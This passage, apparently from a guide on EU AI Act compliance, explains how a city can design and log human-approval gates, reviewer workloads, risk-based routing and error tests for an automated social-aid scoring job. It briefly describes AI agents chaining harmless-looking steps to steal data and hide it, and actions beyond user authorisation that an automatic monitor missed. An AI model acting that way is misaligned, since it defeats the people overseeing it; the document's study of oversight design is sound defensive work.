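An approval for one run should work only once. Kodathala and colleagues require the software to consume each approval atomically, meaning it checks the approval and marks it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the scheduler could both find the same approval unused at 02:00 and both start the job. The gate should count a use when the job starts, because a job that crashes halfway may already have written 600 scores. If the city wants to allow one automatic retry, the official can set the maximum number of uses to two.

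### When the input changes every night

The city receives new applications every day, so a digest that covers the input file changes every night. If the official approved the job for all of March, the approval would stop being valid on 2 March, even if the model and settings stayed the same.

One solution is to approve each run separately, with a digest of everything. The other is to approve a fixed version of the job and set limits on its inputs. The first condition of the test then becomes:

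```
a.digest = digest(code, model, settings)  and  input(j) is within a.limits
```

Kodathala and colleagues define such a standing approval as one where every detail must match what the person approved, except for fields that the signed approval expressly leaves open within set limits. The approval also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. The city could require each run to have between 900 and 1,500 applications, the usual columns, no applications from before the last run, and income missing from no more than 2% of applications. The approval might allow 31 runs and expire at the end of the month. The limits have to be part of the signed approval, or somebody could widen them afterwards.

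| | Approving each run | Approving a version with input limits |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 365 | 12, plus nights outside the limits and new versions |
| The official is away | The job expires unless a deputy approves it | The job runs until the approval expires |
| The input file is wrong | The official may notice | The gate holds the job, but only if a limit covers the error |
| What the record shows | A named person approved this run | A named person approved this version and these limits |

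Approving each run gives better evidence for a given night than a standing approval does, provided the official looks at the request. With a standing approval, nobody decides whether tonight's run should go ahead, and the limits catch only the errors someone anticipated. If the export mixed up monthly and annual incomes, the file could still have 1,200 complete applications and pass every limit above. A limit on the average income would probably catch that error.

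### Standing approvals in algorithmic trading

Investment firms already approve versions and limits for their trading algorithms, since nobody could approve every order that a fast program sends. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires senior management to designate a person to authorise each deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that leads to the execution of orders. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues. For each material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. It must also separate its trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

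Automatic controls then block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes. The regulation also limits uses by requiring the trading system to shut off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it. A firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

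ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, gives non-binding guidance on these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), and much of it would help the city write its limits. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The city would have this problem if it set each night's limit relative to the night before. If each night could have 5% more applications than the last, the number could grow from 1,200 to more than 5,100 in 30 nights without breaching the limit. The city should therefore set each limit relative to the figures the official approved.

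ESMA also expects firms that split a large order into small ones to check the total as well as each part. The city likewise needs to check a nightly total, because four jobs of 1,200 applications would each stay under a limit of 1,500 but together reach 4,800. ESMA lists replacing a data feed and retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. Either change should end the city's standing approval.

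Firms must also have hard limits, and ESMA does not count a limit as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it. If 1,900 applications arrive after a rise in energy prices, the submitter should not be able to raise the limit to 2,000 and carry on. The gate should hold the job until the official decides on that run.

However, the trading rules don't show that a standing approval would satisfy Article 14 for the city's social aid job. Trading firms must monitor their algorithms in real time while the algorithms send orders, receive alerts within five seconds and be able to cancel every unexecuted order immediately. Nobody watches the city's job when it runs at 02:00, although its scores have no effect until the morning. ESMA also notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act.

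The city could reasonably combine the two methods by approving the version and its limits each month and deciding separately on any nightly run that falls outside those limits. It cannot do this if the provider's instructions require an official to approve each run.

### Two separate verifications

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(5) requires two people to verify and confirm a remote biometric identification separately before the deployer acts on it. Suppose a camera at a stadium entrance matches a visitor's face with a photo on a list of banned fans. Software could enforce the rule as follows:

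1. It opens a case for this one match and computes a digest of both images and the result.
2. Two people log in individually and examine the images. The software hides the first answer until the second person has answered.
3. It checks each confirmation for the right digest, a person with the required role, and an approval that nobody has revoked and that has not expired.
4. It counts the different people who have validly confirmed the match, and lets staff act on the match only when there are at least two.

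Hiding the first person's answer from the second goes beyond the wording of the Article, which does not define "separately". *Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, suggests it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the person who operates the system. The ban on approving one's own job is therefore stricter than Article 14(5), and software for biometric checks can leave it out.

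Two clicks from one shared account do not meet the Article's requirement for confirmation by two natural persons. If the log shows that "security-desk" confirmed a match at 14:02 and again at 14:03, nobody can tell from those entries whether two guards looked at the images or one guard clicked twice. A shared account is acceptable only if each person first logs in individually, as FedRAMP requires, and the software records that identity with the confirmation. The software also has to check that the confirmations came from different people, since one guard may have two accounts.

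The city can use the same count if it requires two approvers for the scoring job. NIST calls this dual authorisation. As worded on myctrl.tools, *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. For changes to a system, myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* adds that both people need the skills to judge whether the change is correct, and that both are accountable for it. A small benefits office may struggle to meet these conditions. Three trained officials can form only three pairs, and if two of the officials are on holiday, nobody can release the job.

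## Which jobs to hold, and whether approvers review them with care

An approval can pass all six conditions even if the approver never read the request. Reading takes time, and an organisation can work out in advance whether its approvers will have enough of it:

```
load = (held jobs per day × minutes per review) / minutes available per day
```

If the load is above 1, either some jobs expire or the approvers work faster. Suppose the city extends its gate from the scoring job to every automated job it runs, for a total of 240 runs a day. At six minutes per review, the approvers would have 24 hours of work each day. An official might have six usable hours a day after meetings and breaks, so the city would need four officials who spend all of those hours on reviews.

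If the volume grows fivefold, to 1,200 runs a day, the city needs 20 people to keep spending six minutes on each run. If it keeps the same four, they have 72 seconds per run. The standard of review can then fall without anyone at the city deciding to lower it. The officials click faster to keep up, and their approvals remain valid because none of the six conditions depends on how long anyone spent on a request.

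Even for 240 runs, four people are too few if the requests arrive irregularly. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents (programs that choose and carry out their own steps), treats the reviewers as a queue. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait before a review begins is:

```
W = P / (c × μ − λ)
```

Here `c` is the number of reviewers, `μ` the number of requests each can handle per hour, `λ` the number that arrive per hour, and `P` the probability that a request has to wait at all. If 40 requests arrive per hour and each reviewer can handle ten, four reviewers make the denominator zero, and the backlog keeps growing. With a fifth reviewer, the average wait is about three minutes. If the city keeps four reviewers and holds 10% fewer jobs instead, the average wait is about 12 minutes. A 12-minute wait is fine for the scoring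 job, which has until 02:00, but too long for a job that must start within ten minutes.

### What one approval covers

The city can also change how much a person approves at once. The table compares four units of approval for the scoring job. The last row assumes the city replaces the scoring model with an AI agent that takes ten steps per application.

| Unit of approval | Decisions | What the approver can judge | What can slip through |
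|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | One, when the city sets up the job | The purpose, the model and the timetable | Any later change, unless the approval has limits |
| Run | 1 a night | Tonight's input and what has changed | Wrong scores, which do not exist yet |
| Batch of 50 outputs | 24 a night | The scores, as a group | One wrong score among 50 |
| Agent action | 12,000 a night | A single step, such as opening a tax record | A harmful combination of harmless steps |

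Approving the schedule takes almost no time, but it adds little to what the city had without a gate, when somebody had once agreed to a nightly job. Approving each run takes six minutes a night. Approving each batch of 50 scores, at six minutes a batch, takes 2.4 hours a night and allows about seven seconds per score.

Spending six minutes on each application, which is closer to what AESIA recommends, would take 120 hours, or 20 people. Case handlers have to assess the applications anyway, but approving 12,000 agent steps would be entirely new work, and would take 33 hours even at ten seconds a step.

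### Whether every action needs a decision

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues for the smallest unit of oversight, the single action. It describes an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless in a test before deployment, but together the calls can steal the data and hide the theft. An audit of the model cannot catch this, because the harm comes from what the agent does later. The post therefore calls for a recorded decision, with a reason, on every consequential action. It presents this as a requirement of Article 14, although the Article sets no unit of oversight. The post also promotes an open-source tool that produces such records, so it is not a neutral source.

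One commenter, Remy Wehrung, objects that an agent loses the efficiency that made it useful if every step needs approval. Wehrung points out that banks do not review every keystroke of every employee. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, answers that banks do score every transaction in real time and pass a small fraction to people.

Much of the dispute depends on whether software or a person makes the decisions. An organisation can require a decision for every action if software makes and records most of them, but if a person had to make them all, the agent would be useless. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) takes a similar position, treating human approval as a step that a policy should call for selectively. It gives three reasons for not relying on approval alone. A fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. An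 agent may have broken a rule before it asks for anything. And somebody can steer an agent towards the approval through a series of steps that each look innocent.

Showing the approver all the earlier steps would help with the last two problems but make the first one worse. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer given a lot of context under time pressure does more than rubber-stamp.

### Sending only risky jobs to a person

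Besanson gives a worked example of a selective rule, for an agent that places purchase orders:

```
if the action creates a purchase order and the amount >= 50,000 euros:
    hold the order and ask a procurement manager
    if the manager approves:                   send the order
    if the manager changes it:                 check the changed order again
    if the manager refuses:                    the agent makes a new plan
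    if nobody answers within 600 seconds:      refuse
```

The software can apply the rule without judgement because it needs only the type of action and the amount. The AI Act does not specify the threshold or the time limit. In the example, the organisation sets both after consulting its lawyers and purchasing managers. The second check on changed orders is needed because a manager who corrects the supplier could accidentally introduce a different violation.

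The rule lets an order for 49,000 euros go out without anyone seeing it, and it does the same for three orders of 20,000 euros each. An organisation that copies the rule should therefore also add up its orders to each supplier, as ESMA expects trading firms to add up the parts of a large order they have split.

The rule also has to fit the number of reviewers. If the organisation lowers the threshold to 10,000 euros, more orders need a person, and waiting times rise steeply as the reviewers approach full capacity. With the five reviewers from the earlier calculation, a request waits three minutes on average and the review takes six, for a total of nine minutes, close to the limit of 600 seconds. Many requests would exceed the limit, and the software would refuse those orders without anyone deciding on them. If the wait is too long, Besanson suggests adding reviewers, changing the rule or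 blocking such actions outright. The design does not approve waiting requests by default, because the rule would then stop working whenever the reviewers were busiest.

Besanson tested the architecture in a simulated purchasing task. With exact rules like this one, no order broke a hard limit. The result supports the software side of the design, but it isn't evidence of how carefully a real procurement manager would read a 60,000-euro order at the end of a workday.

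The city could hold a job if it scores or ranks people, sends something outside the city administration, deletes records, or uses a version nobody has approved yet. This would be a better rule than one based on the amount of money, which is a poor measure of risk in the city's case. Perhaps 200 of the 240 daily runs only copy files or compile statistics, and the gate could release them automatically and record that it did. Reviewing the other 40 at six minutes each would take four hours. If the city kept all four reviewers, they could spend up to 36 minutes on each run.

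The same kind of rule could select individual outputs. Besanson lists typical rules for each area in Annex III and suggests that systems controlling access to essential services send denials to a person for review. The city could have a second official review applications in the lowest band, but this would miss applicants whom the model wrongly placed in the middle and who might wait months for money they need now.

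Anthropic sorts the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, into three tiers by how much damage they could do, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, go ahead. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model, which allows or blocks it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to intervene.

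Besanson would be wary of the third tier, because a check that depends on another language model adds delay and is unpredictable. Anthropic found that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, most of them presumably harmless, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Whether that is good depends on how many of those 52 actions people would have caught.

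### How people treat approval requests

Coding agents are the best place to look for evidence of how carefully people review requests, because these agents ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. A plan, like a run of the city's job, is large enough to be worth reading. But users may reject a plan simply because they want the program built differently, which doesn't require them to spot any danger.

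Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

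The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify making the automatic check the default, so the rate for attentive professionals is probably higher than 13.6%. But the testers' lack of a personal stake doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, because they had no more at stake at the beginning. With 240 runs a day split among four reviewers, each of the city's officials would handle 60 requests, and the testers had almost stopped refusing anything before they reached that number.

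Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said this, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

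Knowing about the dangers did not help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems were also less careful than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the answers are self-reports, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. A yearly training session about automation bias will probably do little to make a city's approvers more careful.

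Developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to carelessly approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check.

Many approval requests don't give approvers enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in the file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show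 whether the user could undo the action. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since users may only be tired or need to keep working.

The city's request should therefore show what has changed since last night. "Run social-aid-scoring, 1,200 applications" contains nothing the official could object to. If the request shows that the average monthly income in the file has risen from 1,100 to 13,200 euros since yesterday, the official can see that somebody has probably mixed up monthly and annual figures.

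### Whether fewer requests mean better reviews

Asking people to review less often may not be enough to make them review carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something close to this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

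The experiment compared three designs. In the first, each action needed a participant's approval. In the second, an AI model released some actions and passed the rest to participants, including all seven that were out of scope. In the third, participants set rules beforehand for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

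| Design | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Out-of-scope requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model screens first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Own rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants who set their own rules received far fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, but they also blocked fewer of the actions they should have stopped. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually approved the requests that followed. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead under this design.

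The last column somewhat exaggerates the difference. People who had chosen "never" for a category did not see those requests, so the most cautious participants are missing from that column. The blocking rate includes them and was still the lowest of the three. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and Yan recruited some participants for the third design separately, after the random assignment.

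The city sets rules in advance when it gives a standing approval with input limits. The experiment suggests that these limits should settle as much as possible without asking an official. For instance, if the file is missing income for 20% of applicants, the gate could refuse the job, because asking an official whether to run it anyway encourages them to say yes.

### Automation bias

The case handlers face a related problem in the morning, when they see a score before forming their own opinion. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, and it persists with newer AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

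The finding about effort applies to approval screens. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, the design favours approval. The city could require a one-sentence explanation for both decisions or for neither.

The size of the effect depends on who is deciding. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Participants first made an identification themselves, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. The experiment measured only how often people followed bad advice, not how often they missed a problem because no system warned them. The second mistake is probably more common at a gate, where a faulty input file arrives without any warning.

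There is also evidence that laboratory studies overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. The city's case handlers are also experts in their field, so they would probably do better than online workers if they have enough time and their managers do not reward them only for speed.

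### Review times at Cigna

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had the expertise to review claims but apparently not the time. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PXDX system, which compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Claims for anything not on the list went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files, and one recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds.

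A single doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At six minutes each, it would have taken 12,100 hours, which is more work than 30 people could do in that time. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

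PXDX matched codes against a list and was hardly artificial intelligence by today's standards. But a named, qualified doctor signed every denial, so a record containing only the signature would have looked in order. The timing figures revealed the practice. An approvals log can reveal the same pattern if it records when the approver opened the request as well as when they decided.

Review time is better for finding bad reviews than for confirming good ones. An official who approves a request after two seconds has not read its 40-line summary, but one who takes 25 minutes may have studied it carefully or may have opened it and left the desk. The city should also not set a minimum review time, because officials would then just wait until it passed before approving.

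### Planted errors

Deliberately showing approvers errors is a more direct way to test whether they catch them. AESIA suggests a test mode for this, which it calls "forced error". In its social aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range.

Keeping the test separate from live operation prevents a planted error from becoming a real one. But people pay more attention when they know they are taking a test, so a good result probably overstates how many errors they catch on an ordinary evening. Anthropic's testers also knew that they were in a study, but the dangerous prompt appeared without warning among ordinary ones. The city could do the same by giving officials a long practice queue in which only a few requests are faulty.

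Suppose the city plants 50 errors and its officials catch 41, a detection rate of 82%. With only 50 errors, chance plays a considerable part. A common way of calculating the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, gives:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 0.82, n = 50, z = 1.96   →   0.69 to 0.90
```

The 95% confidence interval for the share of such errors that officials catch runs from 69% to 90%. If a second test gave 76%, the city could not conclude that its officials had become less careful. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 87%.

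The average can also hide poor detection of subtle errors. The officials might have caught all 20 obvious errors, such as an empty file, but only 21 of 30 subtle ones, such as slightly outdated incomes. The city should report the two groups separately, because otherwise somebody could raise the overall rate by planting more empty files.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such tests with checklists, which are much cheaper. An auditor can confirm that the officials have had training on automation bias and that a stop button exists, but neither fact shows that anyone detects a wrong output. Tests with real people do show this, but they need specialists to design them, the results may not carry over to another office, and nobody has established how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining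 the two methods, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. For the city, a sensible minimum would be a test before the system goes live and another whenever the model or most of the officials change.

### What a refusal rate can show

The easiest measure to obtain is the share of jobs that approvers refuse, which the city can calculate from its log. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes similar indicators. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) lists error-detection rates, the frequency of overrides and reaction times among them. It adds that when there are almost no overrides, the system may be excellent or people may rely on it too much.

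A calculation can help tell the two apart. Suppose a share `f` of all runs is faulty and the approver catches a share `d` of the faulty ones. If the faults are independent of each other and the approver never refuses a good run, the chance of no refusals in `n` runs is:

```
P(no refusals) = (1 − f × d)^n
```

If 2% of runs are faulty, 500 runs should include about ten bad ones. The chance that an approver never refuses any of the 500 then depends heavily on how many faults they catch:

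| Share of faulty runs the approver catches | Chance of no refusals in 500 runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004%, or about 1 in 24,000 |
| 82%, as in the city's test | 0.03% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 26% |
| 0% | 100% |

Zero refusals would therefore be very unlikely from an approver who catches every fault, but unsurprising from one who catches as few as Anthropic's testers did. This conclusion depends on the assumption that 2% of runs are faulty. If only one run in 1,000 is faulty, even a perfect approver has a 61% chance of never refusing anything in 500 runs. Faults may also cluster, because the same broken export can spoil every run for a week, and the formula then underestimates the chance of zero refusals.

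So the city needs an estimate of the fault rate that does not come from the approvers. It could have somebody else re-examine a random sample of approved runs in detail, or count the errors that case handlers and applicants report later. It should not set a target for refusals. An official who has to refuse 2% of jobs will refuse sound ones if too few are faulty, and the office will go without scores on those nights.

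The planted-error test makes the refusal rate more useful. If the officials catch 82% of faults, and real faults resemble the planted ones, then 500 runs without a refusal suggest that fewer than about 0.7% of runs were faulty. Without a known detection rate, the same 500 approvals are equally consistent with a faultless export and with an official who approves every run without reviewing it.

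## What the approvals log must record

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log certain events, and requires providers and deployers to keep those logs, but it does not list the fields an approvals log must contain. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which it requires the log to identify the people who checked a result. The city has to work out what else a regulator might want to know about an approval and record it at the time, because much of it cannot be reconstructed later.

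### What a system must be able to log

The rule on record-keeping, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives with its new starting dates, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logging must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it. For the city, a retrained model or a run with half the incomes missing could count.
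- The provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market. The software company might want error counts from all its customers.
- The deployer's own monitoring of how the system operates.

An approval doesn't obviously serve any of these purposes. A refusal more plausibly does, at least when the official refuses a run because the data look wrong, since monitoring is supposed to detect that kind of event.

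For remote biometric identification, the Article requires the system to be able to log, at minimum, the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the stadium camera matches a visitor with a banned fan, the log must include the identities of both guards who confirmed the match.

No other provision appears to require a named approver for each run, although a few have similar requirements. Article 26(2) requires the city to assign oversight to particular people, but not to record each decision they make. Under Article 26(10), as given on the European Commission's page, police who search recorded footage for a suspect usually need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, and must document each use in the police file. That authorisation covers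 the use of a system in an investigation rather than a single run. The provider's declaration of conformity names the person who signed it, but that person vouches for the product and does not approve individual jobs.

Compliance tools often require more log fields than the law does. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads an organisation's answers to a questionnaire and flags gaps. The software treats an operator ID, an input reference and risk flags as mandatory log fields. These are sensible, but Article 12 doesn't list any of them for a system like the city's. A missing operator ID weakens the city's evidence but is not in itself a breach.

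### How long to keep the logs

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs, and Article 26(6) places a nearly identical duty on deployers. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the scoring system runs on the city's servers, the software company may have no logs to keep. If the company hosts the system, the city should make sure that its contract gives it access to the logs.

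Six months is probably too short a time to keep logs for social aid. Suppose the job runs in the early hours of 15 March 2028 and the city turns down one of the applicants on 3 April. The applicant objects, loses, and goes to court, which hears the case in January 2029. If the city deletes its logs after six months, it will have no record of that night after mid-September 2028. A period that covers the usual time for objections and appeals would suit the purpose of the system better. After that, the city could delete everything except the records of nights with a decision still in dispute. It would have to keep a night's whole record even for one open case, because the record covers all 1,200 applications.

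According to Sharma, most mid-sized companies have a log retention policy, but many cannot prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The city could test for both problems once a year by asking somebody who did not build the gate to find the record for a given night.

### The scheduler's log may fall outside these duties

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover the logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The city's approvals log comes from a gate in the city's own scheduler, which also starts backups and payroll runs and which the software company may never have seen. Read literally, the two articles do not cover this log, so their six-month minimum does not apply to it.

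What the Act requires for the approvals log depends on how the city came to have the gate. If the software company ships the gate as part of the scoring system, the system generates the log, and both articles apply. If the company's instructions tell the city to have an official approve each run, the scheduler still generates the log, but Article 26(1) requires the city to follow those instructions, and without a record it could hardly show that it had. If the city's IT department added the gate on its own initiative, the Act probably doesn't require the city to keep the log.

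A regulator could reply that the model, the scheduler and the gate form a single AI system because the city uses them as one. The Act's definition of an AI system does not separate a model from the software around it. But the same argument would also make the file server and the staff directory part of the system, and it has no obvious limit.

The city should keep the approvals log for as long as it keeps the system's own logs. If it deletes approvals after 30 days, it can still show that the job ran at 02:00, but not that anyone approved it.

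### Who may ask for the records

The gap has less effect on what the city may have to hand over. Article 74 applies the EU's general market surveillance rules, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems and treats deployers as operators under those rules. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems, can therefore require the city to provide documents, data and information relevant to compliance, not only logs that the system generated. Article 26(12) also obliges deployers to cooperate with the competent authorities in any action they take on a high-risk system to implement the Act. An authority can ask for the approvals log to find out who released the job on 15 March, whether or not the city had a duty to keep that log.

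Article 21 requires the software company, as the provider, to respond to a reasoned request from a competent authority by supplying the documents that demonstrate the system's conformity and giving access to the automatic logs under its control. The company can't supply an approvals log that exists only in the city's scheduler, so an authority that starts with the company will then have to ask the city for it.

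Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights also have access to documentation that organisations create or maintain under the Act, if they need it for their work. An equality body might use this power to investigate whether the scores disadvantage single parents. The city could argue that Article 77 doesn't cover its approvals log, because it keeps the log voluntarily and not under the Act. That argument wouldn't stop the data protection authority, which can order the city to provide any information it needs for its tasks, and an approvals log contains a lot of personal data. When police search recorded footage, both the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority can ask for the documentation in the police file, except for sensitive operational data.

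### Approvers' personal data

An approvals log also records how individual officials work, including when they log in, how long they read and how often they refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires the city to have a legal ground for keeping this data, to collect only what it needs for its purpose, and to delete or anonymise the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. The AI Act's retention rules are expressly subject to data protection law, so Article 26(6) would not justify keeping every official's review times forever.

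If the approvals log falls outside Article 26(6), the city needs another legal ground for keeping it. That ground is most likely its public task of running the aid scheme properly, which includes being able to show that competent people oversaw the scoring. The city should put the ground and the retention period in writing before logging starts, and tell the officials about both.

Several choices reduce the amount of personal data without weakening the evidence much:

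- The log can identify approvers by personnel number, with the names in a separate list that few people can open. The numbers are still personal data, because the city can look up the names.
- The log needs the date on which an official passed the training and the date on which it lapses. It doesn't need the exam mark.
- If the request shows sample applications, a saved copy contains applicants' names and incomes. A summary with totals and averages avoids this.
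- Once the retention period ends, the city can delete the personnel numbers and keep only monthly counts of approvals, refusals and expiries.

Review times are the most sensitive item in the log. The city needs them to spot careless or overloaded officials. If managers used them to rank staff, that would be a purpose the city had not stated, and officials would soon learn which times make them look good.

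### From a regulator's questions to fields

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 thread on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion forum, contains members' opinions and has no official weight, but it describes the practical problem well. Thokozile Phiri gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, many hospitals could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what was on the screen, which model version produced the recommendation, or whether the clinician could still have intervened. Royce Priem adds that information about what the clinician saw and whether they could intervene was available only at that moment. Later paperwork cannot recover it if no software recorded it then.

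For the city, a regulator's likely questions lead to the following fields.

| Question | Fields to record | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | Personnel number, method of login | Identification only for biometric matches, Article 12(3)(d) |
| With what authority and training? | Role, start and end of the delegation, training date and expiry | Competent, trained people with authority, Article 26(2), but no particular record |
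| Which exact job? | Job number, job digest, model version, settings, input file | Nothing specific about approvals |
| What were they shown? | Saved copy of the request as it appeared | Nothing specific |
| How long did they have? | Times of notification, opening and decision, deadline, end of shift | Nothing specific |
| Could they have refused? | Options on the screen, whether refusal needed anyone's consent, latest time at which it would have stopped the job | The ability to decide not to use the system, Article 14(4)(d), but no record of it |
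| What then ran? | Digest at the start, result of the check, start and end times, number of outputs | Automatic logs of the system, Article 12 |
| What did not run normally? | One entry for each refusal, expiry, revocation and emergency override, with the reason | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, Article 12(2) |

The city should save the request itself, because the template and the data behind it can both change. If the IT department improves the screen in May, the new version won't show what the official saw in March. The saved copy also shows what was missing from the request, such as the average income.

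If the log recorded only approvals, a regulator could not tell an official who refuses 2% of runs from one who refuses none. Refusals can also be evidence against the city. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used according to the instructions, must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Five refusals in two weeks, all for the same strange scores in the previous night's output, would show quite precisely when the city first had reason to suspect a risk. An organisation that left refusals out of the log to avoid creating such evidence could not show that anybody had ever refused a run.

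Forum members disagree about how much of the official's reasoning the log should record. Mototsugu Shiraki proposes four elements: what the decision was about, what the person was trying to protect, what they were allowed to decide, and why they decided as they did. Wehrung, who earlier objected to approving every step an agent takes, expects AI monitoring agents to capture most of the context automatically. Shiraki replies that such agents can confirm that a person took a step but cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded. Shiraki is right, but an official who had to fill in four text boxes for every run would probably start copying the previous day's answers, so asking for one sentence per decision is likely to produce a more honest record.

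### A complete record for one night

The approval record for the city's job of 14 March 2028 is shown below, followed by the entry the scheduler adds when the job runs. The digests are shortened.

```
APPROVAL RECORD 2028-03-14/01
job                 88213, social-aid-scoring
legal category      AI Act, Annex III, point 5(a)
job digest          9f2c...41ab
contents            model 4.2, settings version 17,
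                    input file of 14 March, 1,200 applications
submitted           14 March 2028, 18:00:00, service account
edited by           nobody since the last approved version
approver            P-1047, logged in with a hardware key
role                releasing official, social aid
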